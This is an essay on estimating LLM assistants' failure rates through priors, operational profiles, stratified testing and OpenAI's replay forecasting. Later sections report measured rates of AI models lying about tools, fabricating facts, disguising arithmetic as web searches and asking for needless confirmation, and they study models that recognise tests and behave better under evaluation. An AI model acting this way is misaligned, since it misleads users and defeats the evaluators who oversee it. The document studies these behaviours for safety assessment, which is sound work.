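Engineers also have trouble justifying θ for conventional systems. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues give the example of someone who is 90% sure that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 because the developers followed IEC 61508 at its highest level, though they say they are not recommending this as a sound argument. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough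 and costly assessments before operation were badly wrong.

For a limit of one in a million, running the tests may cost less than defending θ. By the earlier estimates, 3 million tests cost between $10,000 and $1.2 million, so θ = 90% would save at most about $900,000. For a limit of one in 100 million, the saving could reach almost $90 million, but the assessor would have to be 90% sure of a rate of one in a billion.

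### From an old version to a new one

The most plentiful evidence is usually the record of the version already in service. IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, object that this discards relevant evidence. They ask the assessor to state a confidence φ that the new system is no worse than the old one. The assessor can base φ on evidence such as a better development method, the repair of a known fault or an added safety monitor. None of these justifies certainty. Repairs, for example, sometimes introduce new faults. The more often similar changes have made systems worse, the lower φ should be.

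The case for reusing earlier evidence is strongest when the only change is an added monitor. If the monitor can only stop unsafe actions, the new system's failures are a subset of the old one's. The same holds for a filter that replaces an assistant's bad answers with a harmless refusal, at least for single answers. The argument is weaker for a whole conversation, because a refusal changes what the user writes next.

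Retraining gives much weaker grounds for φ. A retrained model can be better on average but worse on the few prompts that produce severe failures. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

Zhao and colleagues derive the least favourable prior for a pair of versions when the assessor has confidence θ in the old one and φ in the improvement. If the old version's failure rate could be as low as zero, this prior has three parts:

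- Both versions fail at rate ε, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both fail at rate b, with probability 1 − θ.
- The old version never fails and the new one fails at rate b, with probability 1 − φ.

The table applies this to the running example, with θ at 90%. It shows how many failure-free tests of the new version are needed for 95% confidence.

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | No record of the old version | 3 million conversations without failure | 30 million | 300 million |
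|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.95 million | none | 1.6 million | 32 million |
| 95% | 1.3 million | 0.56 million | 3.5 million | 33 million |
| 90% | 1.7 million | 1.3 million | 4.3 million | 34 million |
| 80% | 2.3 million | 2.2 million | 5.2 million | 35 million |

A record of 3 million conversations reduces the number of tests needed, especially when φ is high. But with a perfect record of 300 million conversations, a month of the assistant's traffic, the new version would need over 30 million tests, ten times as many as the zero-failure bound. An old version that failed once in 10 million conversations would almost certainly have failed at least once in that month, so the perfect record favours the third possibility, in which the old version never fails and the new one is worse.

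The old version's good record is not a sensible reason to run 32 million tests. The result shows that θ and φ omit something the assessor probably believes, for example that an update is unlikely to turn an almost perfect assistant into a poor one. If the assessor can justify a limit on how much worse the new version might be, the problem shrinks.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old version's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. An improvement may have turned a very bad system into a moderately bad one, which is harder to expose by testing. In one of their examples, the old system's distribution is a Beta with α = 0.9 and β = 900, and the new system passes 100,000 tests. Using the old distribution as the prior gives an expected failure rate of 9 per million, while the worst case is 26 per million.

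### Can a language model be perfect?

A small conventional program might contain no faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this possibility to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software for far more flights than anyone could test. If the software is fault-free with probability f, and otherwise fails with probability q on each flight, its chance of surviving n flights is

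f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't, so the chance of survival never falls below f. Regulators also need some protection in case the software has faults. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators first seek confidence in the first few months of a small fleet, then use the failure-free record from those months to support confidence in a longer period with more aircraft.

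This argument does not carry over directly to a language model. The usual method of turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. If the service samples from all tokens, every answer, including harmful ones, has some chance of appearing, so f is zero for the model alone. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens, which makes some answers impossible, but someone would still have to show that no prompt leads to a severe failure.

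For the mathematics to work, the failure rate only has to be close enough to zero. At 10 million conversations a day, an assistant that fails once in a trillion conversations has a 96% chance of going ten years without a failure. It is harder to justify believing that the rate is that low. An expert might think that a simple, formally verified system may be completely correct, or might know that a system is too complex to be correct but expect it to fail extremely rarely. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable making the first claim. Only the second could apply to a language model, and the repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues counts against it for harmful requests.

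Perfection is a more reasonable claim for the ordinary code around a model than for the model itself. Zhao's hypothetical billing assistant can read a summary of an account and recommend that a person take over, but it has no permission to change the account. Engineers can verify the code that enforces this restriction and may come to believe it has no faults. Faultless code would prevent the assistant from making unauthorised changes to accounts, however many conversations it handles. The assistant could still give wrong advice about a bill, and how often it does so depends on what customers ask.

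## How can real use be described well enough to test against it?

A failure rate is an average over the operational profile, so measuring it requires knowing what people ask for and how often. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories developed the standard procedure for this, and most of it applies to language models. The hard parts are accounting for rare kinds of request and for the many ways to word the same request.

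### Musa's procedure

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, builds a profile in five steps:

1. List the groups of customers who acquire the system and estimate each group's share of use.
2. Within each customer group, list the types of user and their shares.
3. List the modes in which the system runs, such as normal traffic, overload and maintenance.
4. List the functions that people use in each mode, described as they see them.
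5. Translate the functions into operations, meaning tasks as the software carries them out, and give each a probability.

The shares multiply from one step to the next. If companies account for 30% of an assistant's use, customer-service staff for half of that, and refund questions for a fifth of what those staff ask, then refund questions from customer-service staff are 3% of all use. In a set of slides, Musa (1999) gives the example of Fone Follower, a service that forwards a subscriber's calls. One of its operations, an answered voice call that involves no pager, has a probability of 0.18. Testers then draw operations at random in proportion to their probabilities.

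Customers can differ so much that a single profile fits none of them. *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) addresses this by describing how customers configure a system separately from how they use it, then combining the two descriptions into a manageable number of test environments. The same separation suits an assistant that many companies deploy with their own instructions and tools.

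An inaccurate operational profile can make a reliability prediction wrong even if the tests are sound. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in its beta test differed from what its developers expected from earlier testing, and attributes the gap to differences in operational profile.

### From telephone calls to prompts

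The designers of a telephone service decide its operations, but users of an assistant can type anything, so the assessor has to sort their requests into classes afterwards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues outline how to do this from real usage data. The operator collects logs, assigns each task to a class using rules or an automatic classifier, and converts the number of tasks in each class into probabilities. It updates these probabilities as new logs arrive.

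The tester then runs tests within each class and weights the results. If class k has a share w_k of use and a failure rate q_k, the overall failure rate is

q = Σ w_k · q_k, summed over all classes.

Good classes separate demands that are likely to fail from the rest. *More Agents, More Reliable?* asks for classes within which the assessor has no reason to expect one demand to be harder than another. The operator must also be able to tell a demand's class from the input alone. The paper's case study is a workflow that reads official web pages about chemicals and lists their hazard statements. The paper separates substances with one statement from those with several. Sorting a usage log that way would require already knowing the answers, so the paper suggests using something visible in the input instead, such as the size of the molecule.

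Classifiers misfile some conversations, but this does little harm if the operator defines each class as whatever the classifier puts there and draws test conversations from logs sorted by the same classifier. A misfiled conversation then counts, with the right weight, in its assigned class. This doesn't work if testers write their own prompts for a class, because those prompts may differ from what the classifier puts in it.

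Requests that nobody thought to test are more dangerous. If one conversation in 10,000 belongs to a class with no tests, that class alone could contribute up to 100 failures per million, a hundred times the limit in the running example. Zhao notes that, in general, weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions. The simplest protection is to add a class for "everything else" and draw test conversations from it at random.

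### What is published about real use

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published analyses of their users' conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used language models to sort messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider the study's data the most comprehensive on how groups of people use ChatGPT.

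Anthropic studies usage with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, and the tool groups similar summaries and reports only groups large enough to protect privacy. In the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses this approach, more than a third of conversations on Claude.ai concerned computer and mathematical tasks. The two companies categorise conversations differently, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference in their users. A developer who used one company's profile to test the other's assistant would therefore be testing it on the wrong mix of tasks.

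These studies are of limited use for rare failures because they sort conversations into such broad topics. "Practical guidance" could cover both a recipe and the dose of a medicine. Clio's privacy threshold also removes the smallest groups, one of which might account for most of the severe failures.

An operator can examine its own logs in more detail, though Zhao warns that these are incomplete too. Privacy rules limit what the operator may keep, some groups of users leave few records, and the people who send feedback are not typical users. Zhao suggests estimating the common classes from records and collecting extra data on the rare ones that could do serious harm.

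### A rare class that causes most of the failures

The table below divides the running example into three classes, with invented shares and failure rates. "Dose questions" are conversations in which someone asks how much of a medicine to take or give to a child. The overall failure rate is 0.79 per million, which is within the assistant's limit of one per million, but the tester doesn't know this.

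| Class | Share of use | Failures per million conversations in the class | Failures per day | Random test: conversations | Random test: expected failures | Stratified test: conversations | Stratified test: expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 95% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2,850,000 | 0.3 | 2,400,000 | 0.2 |
| Other health, legal and money questions | 4.9% | 2 | 0.98 | 147,000 | 0.3 | 500,000 | 1 |
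| Dose questions | 0.1% | 600 | 6 | 3,000 | 1.8 | 100,000 | 60 |
| Total | 100% | 0.79 | 7.9 | 3,000,000 | 2.4 | 3,000,000 | 61 |

Dose questions make up one in a thousand conversations but cause about three quarters of the failures. A random test of 3 million conversations would include only about 3,000 of them and have a 17% chance of finding no failures among them. A stratified test sets in advance how many conversations to draw from each class. With 100,000 dose questions, it should find about 60 failures, enough to estimate that class's failure rate fairly well and give the developer plenty of examples to study.

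The stratified estimate of the overall rate multiplies each class's observed failure rate by its share of use. If class k has n_k tests, the variance of the estimate is

Σ w_k² · q_k(1 − q_k)/n_k.

The standard error is 0.51 per million for the random test and 0.23 per million for the stratified test. A random test would need about 15 million conversations to match the stratified test's precision. The improvement comes almost entirely from moving tests to the classes where failures are common. Stratifying with the original proportions would barely help. For a given total number of tests, the best allocation makes n_k proportional to w_k · √(q_k(1 − q_k)), which the tester can approximate after a small pilot test.

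Stratification is much less useful for proving that the assistant meets its limit. If the 2.4 million everyday conversations produce no failures, the upper bound for that class is about 1.25 failures per million. Everyday conversations make up 95% of use, so they alone could contribute up to 1.2 failures per million overall, which is already above the limit. In general, if no class produces a failure, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about three times the largest value of w_k/n_k, a class's share of use divided by the number of conversations tested in it. Without prior knowledge, the best plan for a test that finds no failures is therefore to test every class in proportion to its use, which again requires 3 million conversations in total.

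A developer would probably run both tests, starting with a few thousand dose questions. These cost very little and would reveal the worst problem within hours, so the developer could fix it before paying for the full random test.

The weighted sum also shows how much the result depends on the profile. If dose questions were 0.2% of use instead of 0.1%, the failure rate would be 1.4 per million, and the same assistant would exceed its limit. It would reach the limit if dose questions were about 0.134% of use.

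### HIP-LLM

The weighted sum needs a failure rate for every class, and some classes will have few tests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address this with HIP-LLM ("hierarchical imprecise probability"). It divides use into domains, such as coding and reading comprehension, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data-science problems.

Let θ_ij be the probability of success in subdomain j of domain i. Its prior is a Beta distribution with mean μ_i and strength ν_i, where a large ν_i means the subdomains of domain i are expected to perform alike. Because these subdomains share μ_i and ν_i, a result in one also shifts the estimates for the others. The method treats separate domains as independent.

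The assessor doesn't know μ_i and ν_i either, so HIP-LLM gives them distributions of their own, and the assessor chooses ranges for the parameters of those distributions. For example, an assessor might believe that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with about as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would justify. Each combination of values within the ranges defines one prior, which gives one result. HIP-LLM reports the span of all the results, called an envelope.

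With W_i for the share of domain i in total use and Ω_ij for the share of subdomain j within its domain, the overall probability of success is

p = Σ W_i Σ Ω_ij · θ_ij.

The probability that the next n independent tasks all succeed is p^n, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about p. Averaging p first and then raising it to the power n gives a different answer. With a uniform prior and 3 million tests without a failure, the average failure rate is about one in 3 million. Using that average gives a 37% chance of another 3 million successes, but the correct figure is the 50% derived earlier, because the true failure rate may be well below its average.

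The experiments used four models on two coding benchmarks and two sets of reading questions, BoolQ and RACE-H. In place of a profile, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used the sizes of the datasets, which assigned 85% of use to reading questions. They say this is not suitable for real deployments. They then varied the mix of BoolQ and RACE-H questions for two models. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The table weights those scores directly and leaves out the envelopes.

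| Share of reading questions from RACE-H | GPT-4o succeeds on | Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The two models are almost equal on the first mix and 26 points apart on the last. An assessor who knew the profile only roughly could still make a fairly precise claim about Sonnet 4.5, but not about GPT-4o.

The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-4o's score of 55.2% looks doubtful. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions, so GPT-4o's answers may have been misread. The paper's text also ranks GPT-4o second of the four models overall, but the paper's scores and weights would put it last, with about 68% against roughly 80% for each of the others.

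A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% tested whether a better profile improves the estimate. With 1,900 simulated tests and a simple Bayesian model, the estimate was off by 1.3 percentage points when dataset sizes served as the profile and by 0.8 points with the true profile. A smaller error with the true profile is expected, but the 90% interval around that estimate extends almost 3 points each way, so the difference could easily be chance. In a larger simulation, some of the medians HIP-LLM reports lie outside their 90% intervals, which makes those results hard to interpret.

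Sharing evidence between classes needs care when failures are rare. *More Agents, More Reliable?* applies HIP-LLM's default priors to three models reading the pages about chemicals. None failed in about 20 runs each on substances with a single hazard statement. Even so, the upper end of the envelope for those substances was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini and 13.7% for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, partly because Qwen had failed 30 of 70 runs on the other substances.

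In that case the sharing made the estimate more cautious, but it could make the estimate for dose questions less cautious. In the invented example, dose questions fail 6,000 times as often as everyday requests. If the two classes shared a domain and dose questions had few tests, the good record of everyday requests would lower the estimated failure rate for dose questions. An assessor using HIP-LLM should put such a class in its own domain. The assessor would also need to replace the default priors, since each has a mean failure rate of at least 8%.

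### When the usage log is short

A new product may have only a few hundred logged conversations, which makes the shares w_k uncertain as well. *More Agents, More Reliable?* handles this with a method from Peter Walley called the imprecise Dirichlet model. If m_k of M logged demands fall in class k, the expected share of that class lies between

m_k/(M + s) and (m_k + s)/(M + s).

The number s acts as a count of extra demands whose class is unknown. The lower end of the range for class k is its share if none of these demands belong to it, and the upper end is its share if all of them do. The assessor chooses s, often 1 or 2, and does not have to guess the shares in advance. The failure rate is a sum weighted by the shares, so its lowest and highest values come from the most and least favourable shares that stay within these ranges and add up to 100%.

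If a log of 1,000 conversations contains one dose question and s is 2, the share of dose questions lies between 0.10% and 0.30%. With the failure rates in the table, the overall rate lies between 0.8 and 2.0 per million, so the operator can't tell whether the assistant meets its limit. In a log of a million conversations with 1,000 dose questions, the width of the range is almost zero.

This range is still too narrow for a short log, because it covers only the assessor's lack of prior knowledge and not the random variation in which conversations were logged. If a log of 1,000 conversations contains one dose question, the true share could be as high as 0.47% at 95% confidence, which would put the failure rate at 3.0 per million.

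The case study in *More Agents, More Reliable?* had no usage log, so it assumed that 20% of demands concerned substances with a single hazard statement. The resulting range for the failure probability of a three-model voting system was 2.6 percentage points wide. Letting the 20% vary between 5% and 35% widened it to 3.8 points. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from testing only nine substances, and testing more would have helped more than better usage data.

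In the running example, the operator has 10 million conversations a day and can classify a million of them, which is enough to estimate the share of dose questions to within about 6%. But if the testers write their own dose questions, classifier errors matter more than the size of the log. A classifier that wrongly labels one in 1,000 other conversations as dose questions would double the apparent share and raise the estimated failure rate from 0.8 to 1.4 per million. A longer log would not reveal this error, but checking a sample of the labels by hand would.

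### Many wordings of one request

Even an accurate profile can hide variation within a class. Two people may ask for the same thing in different words and get answers of different quality. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024), who changed only the format of prompts containing a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Newer models may be less sensitive. Zhao also points out that the experiment did not measure how often such differences cause failures in use, which depends on the formats people choose.

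The objection matters most when testers write the prompts. Suppose 90% of dose questions use the medicine's standard name and metric units, and the assistant fails on 50 per million of these. The other 10% contain brand names, misspellings or amounts in teaspoons, and the assistant fails on 5,550 per million of those. Its failure rate across all dose questions is then 600 per million, as in the table. Testers who wrote only questions of the first kind would estimate that rate at 50 per million and the assistant's overall failure rate at 0.24 per million, less than a third of the true overall rate.

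Zhao's answer is to add a second distribution. For a group of users u and a demand d, K_u(x | d) is the probability that someone who wants d will express it as the particular input x. The failure rate for that demand is then

q_d = Σ K_u(x | d) · p(x), summed over the wordings x,

where p(x) is the per-prompt failure probability. The profile supplies the frequency of each demand, and K_u supplies the frequencies of its wordings.

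Justifying such a distribution requires evidence that every wording expresses the same demand and has the same acceptable answers, and that the frequencies of the wordings match those of real users. Similar text is not enough to show that two requests are equivalent. For example, Tylenol and Tylenol PM differ by two letters, but the second contains an additional drug. Zhao suggests looking at how users rephrase their own requests, collecting different expressions of the same request from records, and asking people to word a given request themselves. Paraphrases generated by a language model don't show how many users would write each one. Zhao would then compare competing versions of K_u by how well they predict failures in data not used to build them.

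If the frequencies remain uncertain, the assessor can use the worst case over a plausible set of distributions. In the example, if untidy wordings make up between 5% and 20% of dose questions, the overall failure rate is between 0.5 and 1.3 per million. With a worst case of 1.3 per million, the assessor can't claim that the assistant meets its limit.

Zhao also warns against counting the same variation twice. Conversations drawn at random from the logs of a class already contain its wordings, including misspellings, in their natural proportions, so testers don't need a second distribution to describe them. This gives operators a strong practical reason to test on real conversations where privacy rules allow it.

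## How well does replaying past conversations predict failures after release?

Deployment simulation is OpenAI's method for estimating a new model's failure rate before release. It cuts off logged conversations with an older model at a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares these estimates with the failure rates OpenAI measured in ChatGPT after three releases. This comparison is the largest published test of operational testing on language models.

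### How a replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and discards the rest.
2. The new model answers each prefix in an environment built to resemble the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of failure that nobody has named yet.
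4. The developer fixes a grading prompt for each known kind of failure. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

Each answer counts as one demand here. If conversations have about five answers each, the operator in the running example would want at most one severe failure per 5 million answers to be safe.

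A replay ends after one answer, so it doesn't show how users would react to the new model. The earlier answers in each replayed conversation also come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates.

Step 5 compares two sets of flags from the same grader, so the forecast could look very accurate even if the grader missed half of all failures both before and after release. A later section covers this problem.

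### The design of the test

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and use by companies, software developers and OpenAI's own staff, so it covers only part of the operational profile. People may well prefer temporary chats for sensitive questions, in which case the excluded conversations would have a different failure rate.

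GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine concern misaligned behaviour, mostly misleading the user, for example by inventing search results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the replay software and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. Those results therefore couldn't influence the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

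After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the methods it was comparing with replay. One was a programming error, and the other was a mistyped rate for fabricated facts, 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made replay look better.

### Did the forecasts predict the direction of change?

OpenAI usually predicts harmful content by testing a new model on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. If the new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one did, this suggests its failure rate in use will also be higher.

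The main comparison covers 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts. Replay was right in 84% of cases with changes that large when the count also includes misaligned behaviours, which have no difficult prompts.

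The gap between 92% and 54% overstates replay's advantage. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concern extremism, where no model failed on any of them, so the predicted change was zero, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven of ten. Only four of the 13 cases are forecasts for GPT-5.4, though replay was right in all four.

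Difficult tests can also mislead about ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for an August update, reports that the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.3% to 9.9% in conversations about self-harm with simulated, deliberately difficult users. OpenAI saw no such increase in its online experiments.

### Did they predict the rates?

The table shows the rates of seven of the 20 kinds of failure, per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means using a browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to search the web.

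| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

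The best result is in the first row, where replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The worst is calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. In five of the 20 categories, the forecast was off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error for an operator trying to show that a failure rate is below a limit.

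Across the three releases, forecast and real failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were about as accurate as simply assuming that the new model would fail as often as GPT-5.2, which requires no replay. The published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both. Concealing uncertainty is always far more common than extremism, so any method that reflects this will produce a high correlation.

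The team had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the assumption of no change. To test it, they scored each forecast f against the k failures that the grader found in n real answers:

score = −[k · ln f + (n − k) · ln(1 − f)]/n.

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. Replay had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If neither method were better, replay would do at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the hypothesis that replay is better. The forecasts registered before release did no better (p = 0.64).

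This score depends mostly on the common failures. The two largest differences, replay's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts, almost cancel out. The April forecasts had p = 0.20 until the team corrected the mistyped rate for fabricated facts.

In the registered comparison, replay predicted failure rates better than the difficult prompts did, with p = 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The forecasts registered before release had p = 0.13. The difficult prompts are also a weak baseline, because the team converted their results into a failure rate by fitting a line to only three earlier models in each category. For help with non-violent crime, this method forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4.

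Replay predicted the new failure rate more accurately than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. The researchers consider the first group the most important for release decisions. However, assuming no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be. Replay is more useful for warning that something may have changed than for estimating the new rate precisely.

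### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real service or because the old prefixes differ from the new ones. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate on its own prefixes, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

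r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)] · [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)].

The left side is the forecast's error. The first factor on the right is the error from the prefixes, because only the prefixes differ. The second is the error from the environment, because the model and the source of the prefixes are the same. The two errors can partly cancel when one pushes the forecast too high and the other pushes it too low.

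Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. For harassment, replaying GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 failures per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in actual use. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to 54, closer to the actual 63.4. But the same method would have lowered the forecast for non-violent crime from 12 to 8, further from the actual 11.4.

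Prefix errors are harder to remove because the way people use the models keeps changing. The typical category's weekly rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI updating its instructions to the models during these periods, and a lot of it is probably chance. If the weekly rates come from the 200,000 conversations sampled for GPT-5.2, each week has fewer than 30,000 conversations, and a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times. The researchers still suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks instead of the whole previous deployment.

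### Finding failures that nobody has named

The forecasts cover only kinds of failure the developer already tracks. The audit in step 3 is meant to find the others. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found it when they later ran the audit on a replay of that model. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period.

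An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of failure, and the researchers used this result to put an upper bound on the rate of any unknown kind. They assumed that the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that at most ten new kinds exist. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among ten kinds gives 0.5% for each. A failure expected 20 times in the sample has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the bound is 20 in 700,000, or one in 35,000.

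That is almost 30 times the limit in the running example, even before allowing for several answers per conversation. It also requires the audit to catch everything that appears ten times, and the evidence for this comes from one fairly common behaviour the researchers already knew about.

### Models that recognise a test

Operational testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This is reasonable for conventional software, but a language model may recognise a test and behave better. Suppose the assistant in the running example recognises 99% of tests and never fails those. Of 3 million failure-free tests, only about 30,000 would then be evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 to 100 per million.

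*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measures test recognition in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model reads a transcript and decides whether it comes from real use or a test. A monitor checks the model's written reasoning for statements that someone is testing its alignment. Another monitor looks for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the answer will be graded or overseen. The conventional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to provoke deception.

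| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly recognized tests by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests largely involved homework or users trying out the model.

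This is strong evidence that conventional tests are easy to recognise, but weaker evidence that replays are not, because GPT-5.2 had written the earlier answers in the conversations it was continuing. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier answers are not in its own style.

### Agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder for agents because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and those files will have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, using only tasks for which they could recover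 the complete state of the code.

The simulator had four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that identical calls could return identical results
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the final turn and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

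The result depends on how good the judge is. In tests for later models, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, picked the simulated version about 42% of the time. A convincing simulation also doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate. In a more direct check of accuracy, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error.

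Test recognition may be a bigger problem for agents than for chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% for Astra more informative, because several different models had done the original work. Rates of metagaming were almost identical in replay and real use.

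These results don't show whether Astra recognises replays or just mentions tests more often in all its work. Comparing its replays with its own real work would help. A comment on a forum summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that such remarks often follow tool errors or unexpected file changes, which also happen in real use.

### Use in later releases

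OpenAI has continued to use replay, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the method "still experimental" and acknowledges that its biases are sometimes significant. The card's forecasts cover the model without its filters and other safeguards, so OpenAI expected lower rates in the actual service. A replay for the running example would have to include the filters.

By July, the replay environment had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To cancel errors that affect both models equally, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and compared the results. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer harmful answers on mental health. OpenAI treated a change as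 significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so with 20 categories and no real changes, up to about two would pass by chance.

In the same card, OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had since changed the replay software too much. This is a serious gap, since checking forecasts after release is the fifth step of the method. A developer could avoid it by keeping the old software and graders until the check is complete.

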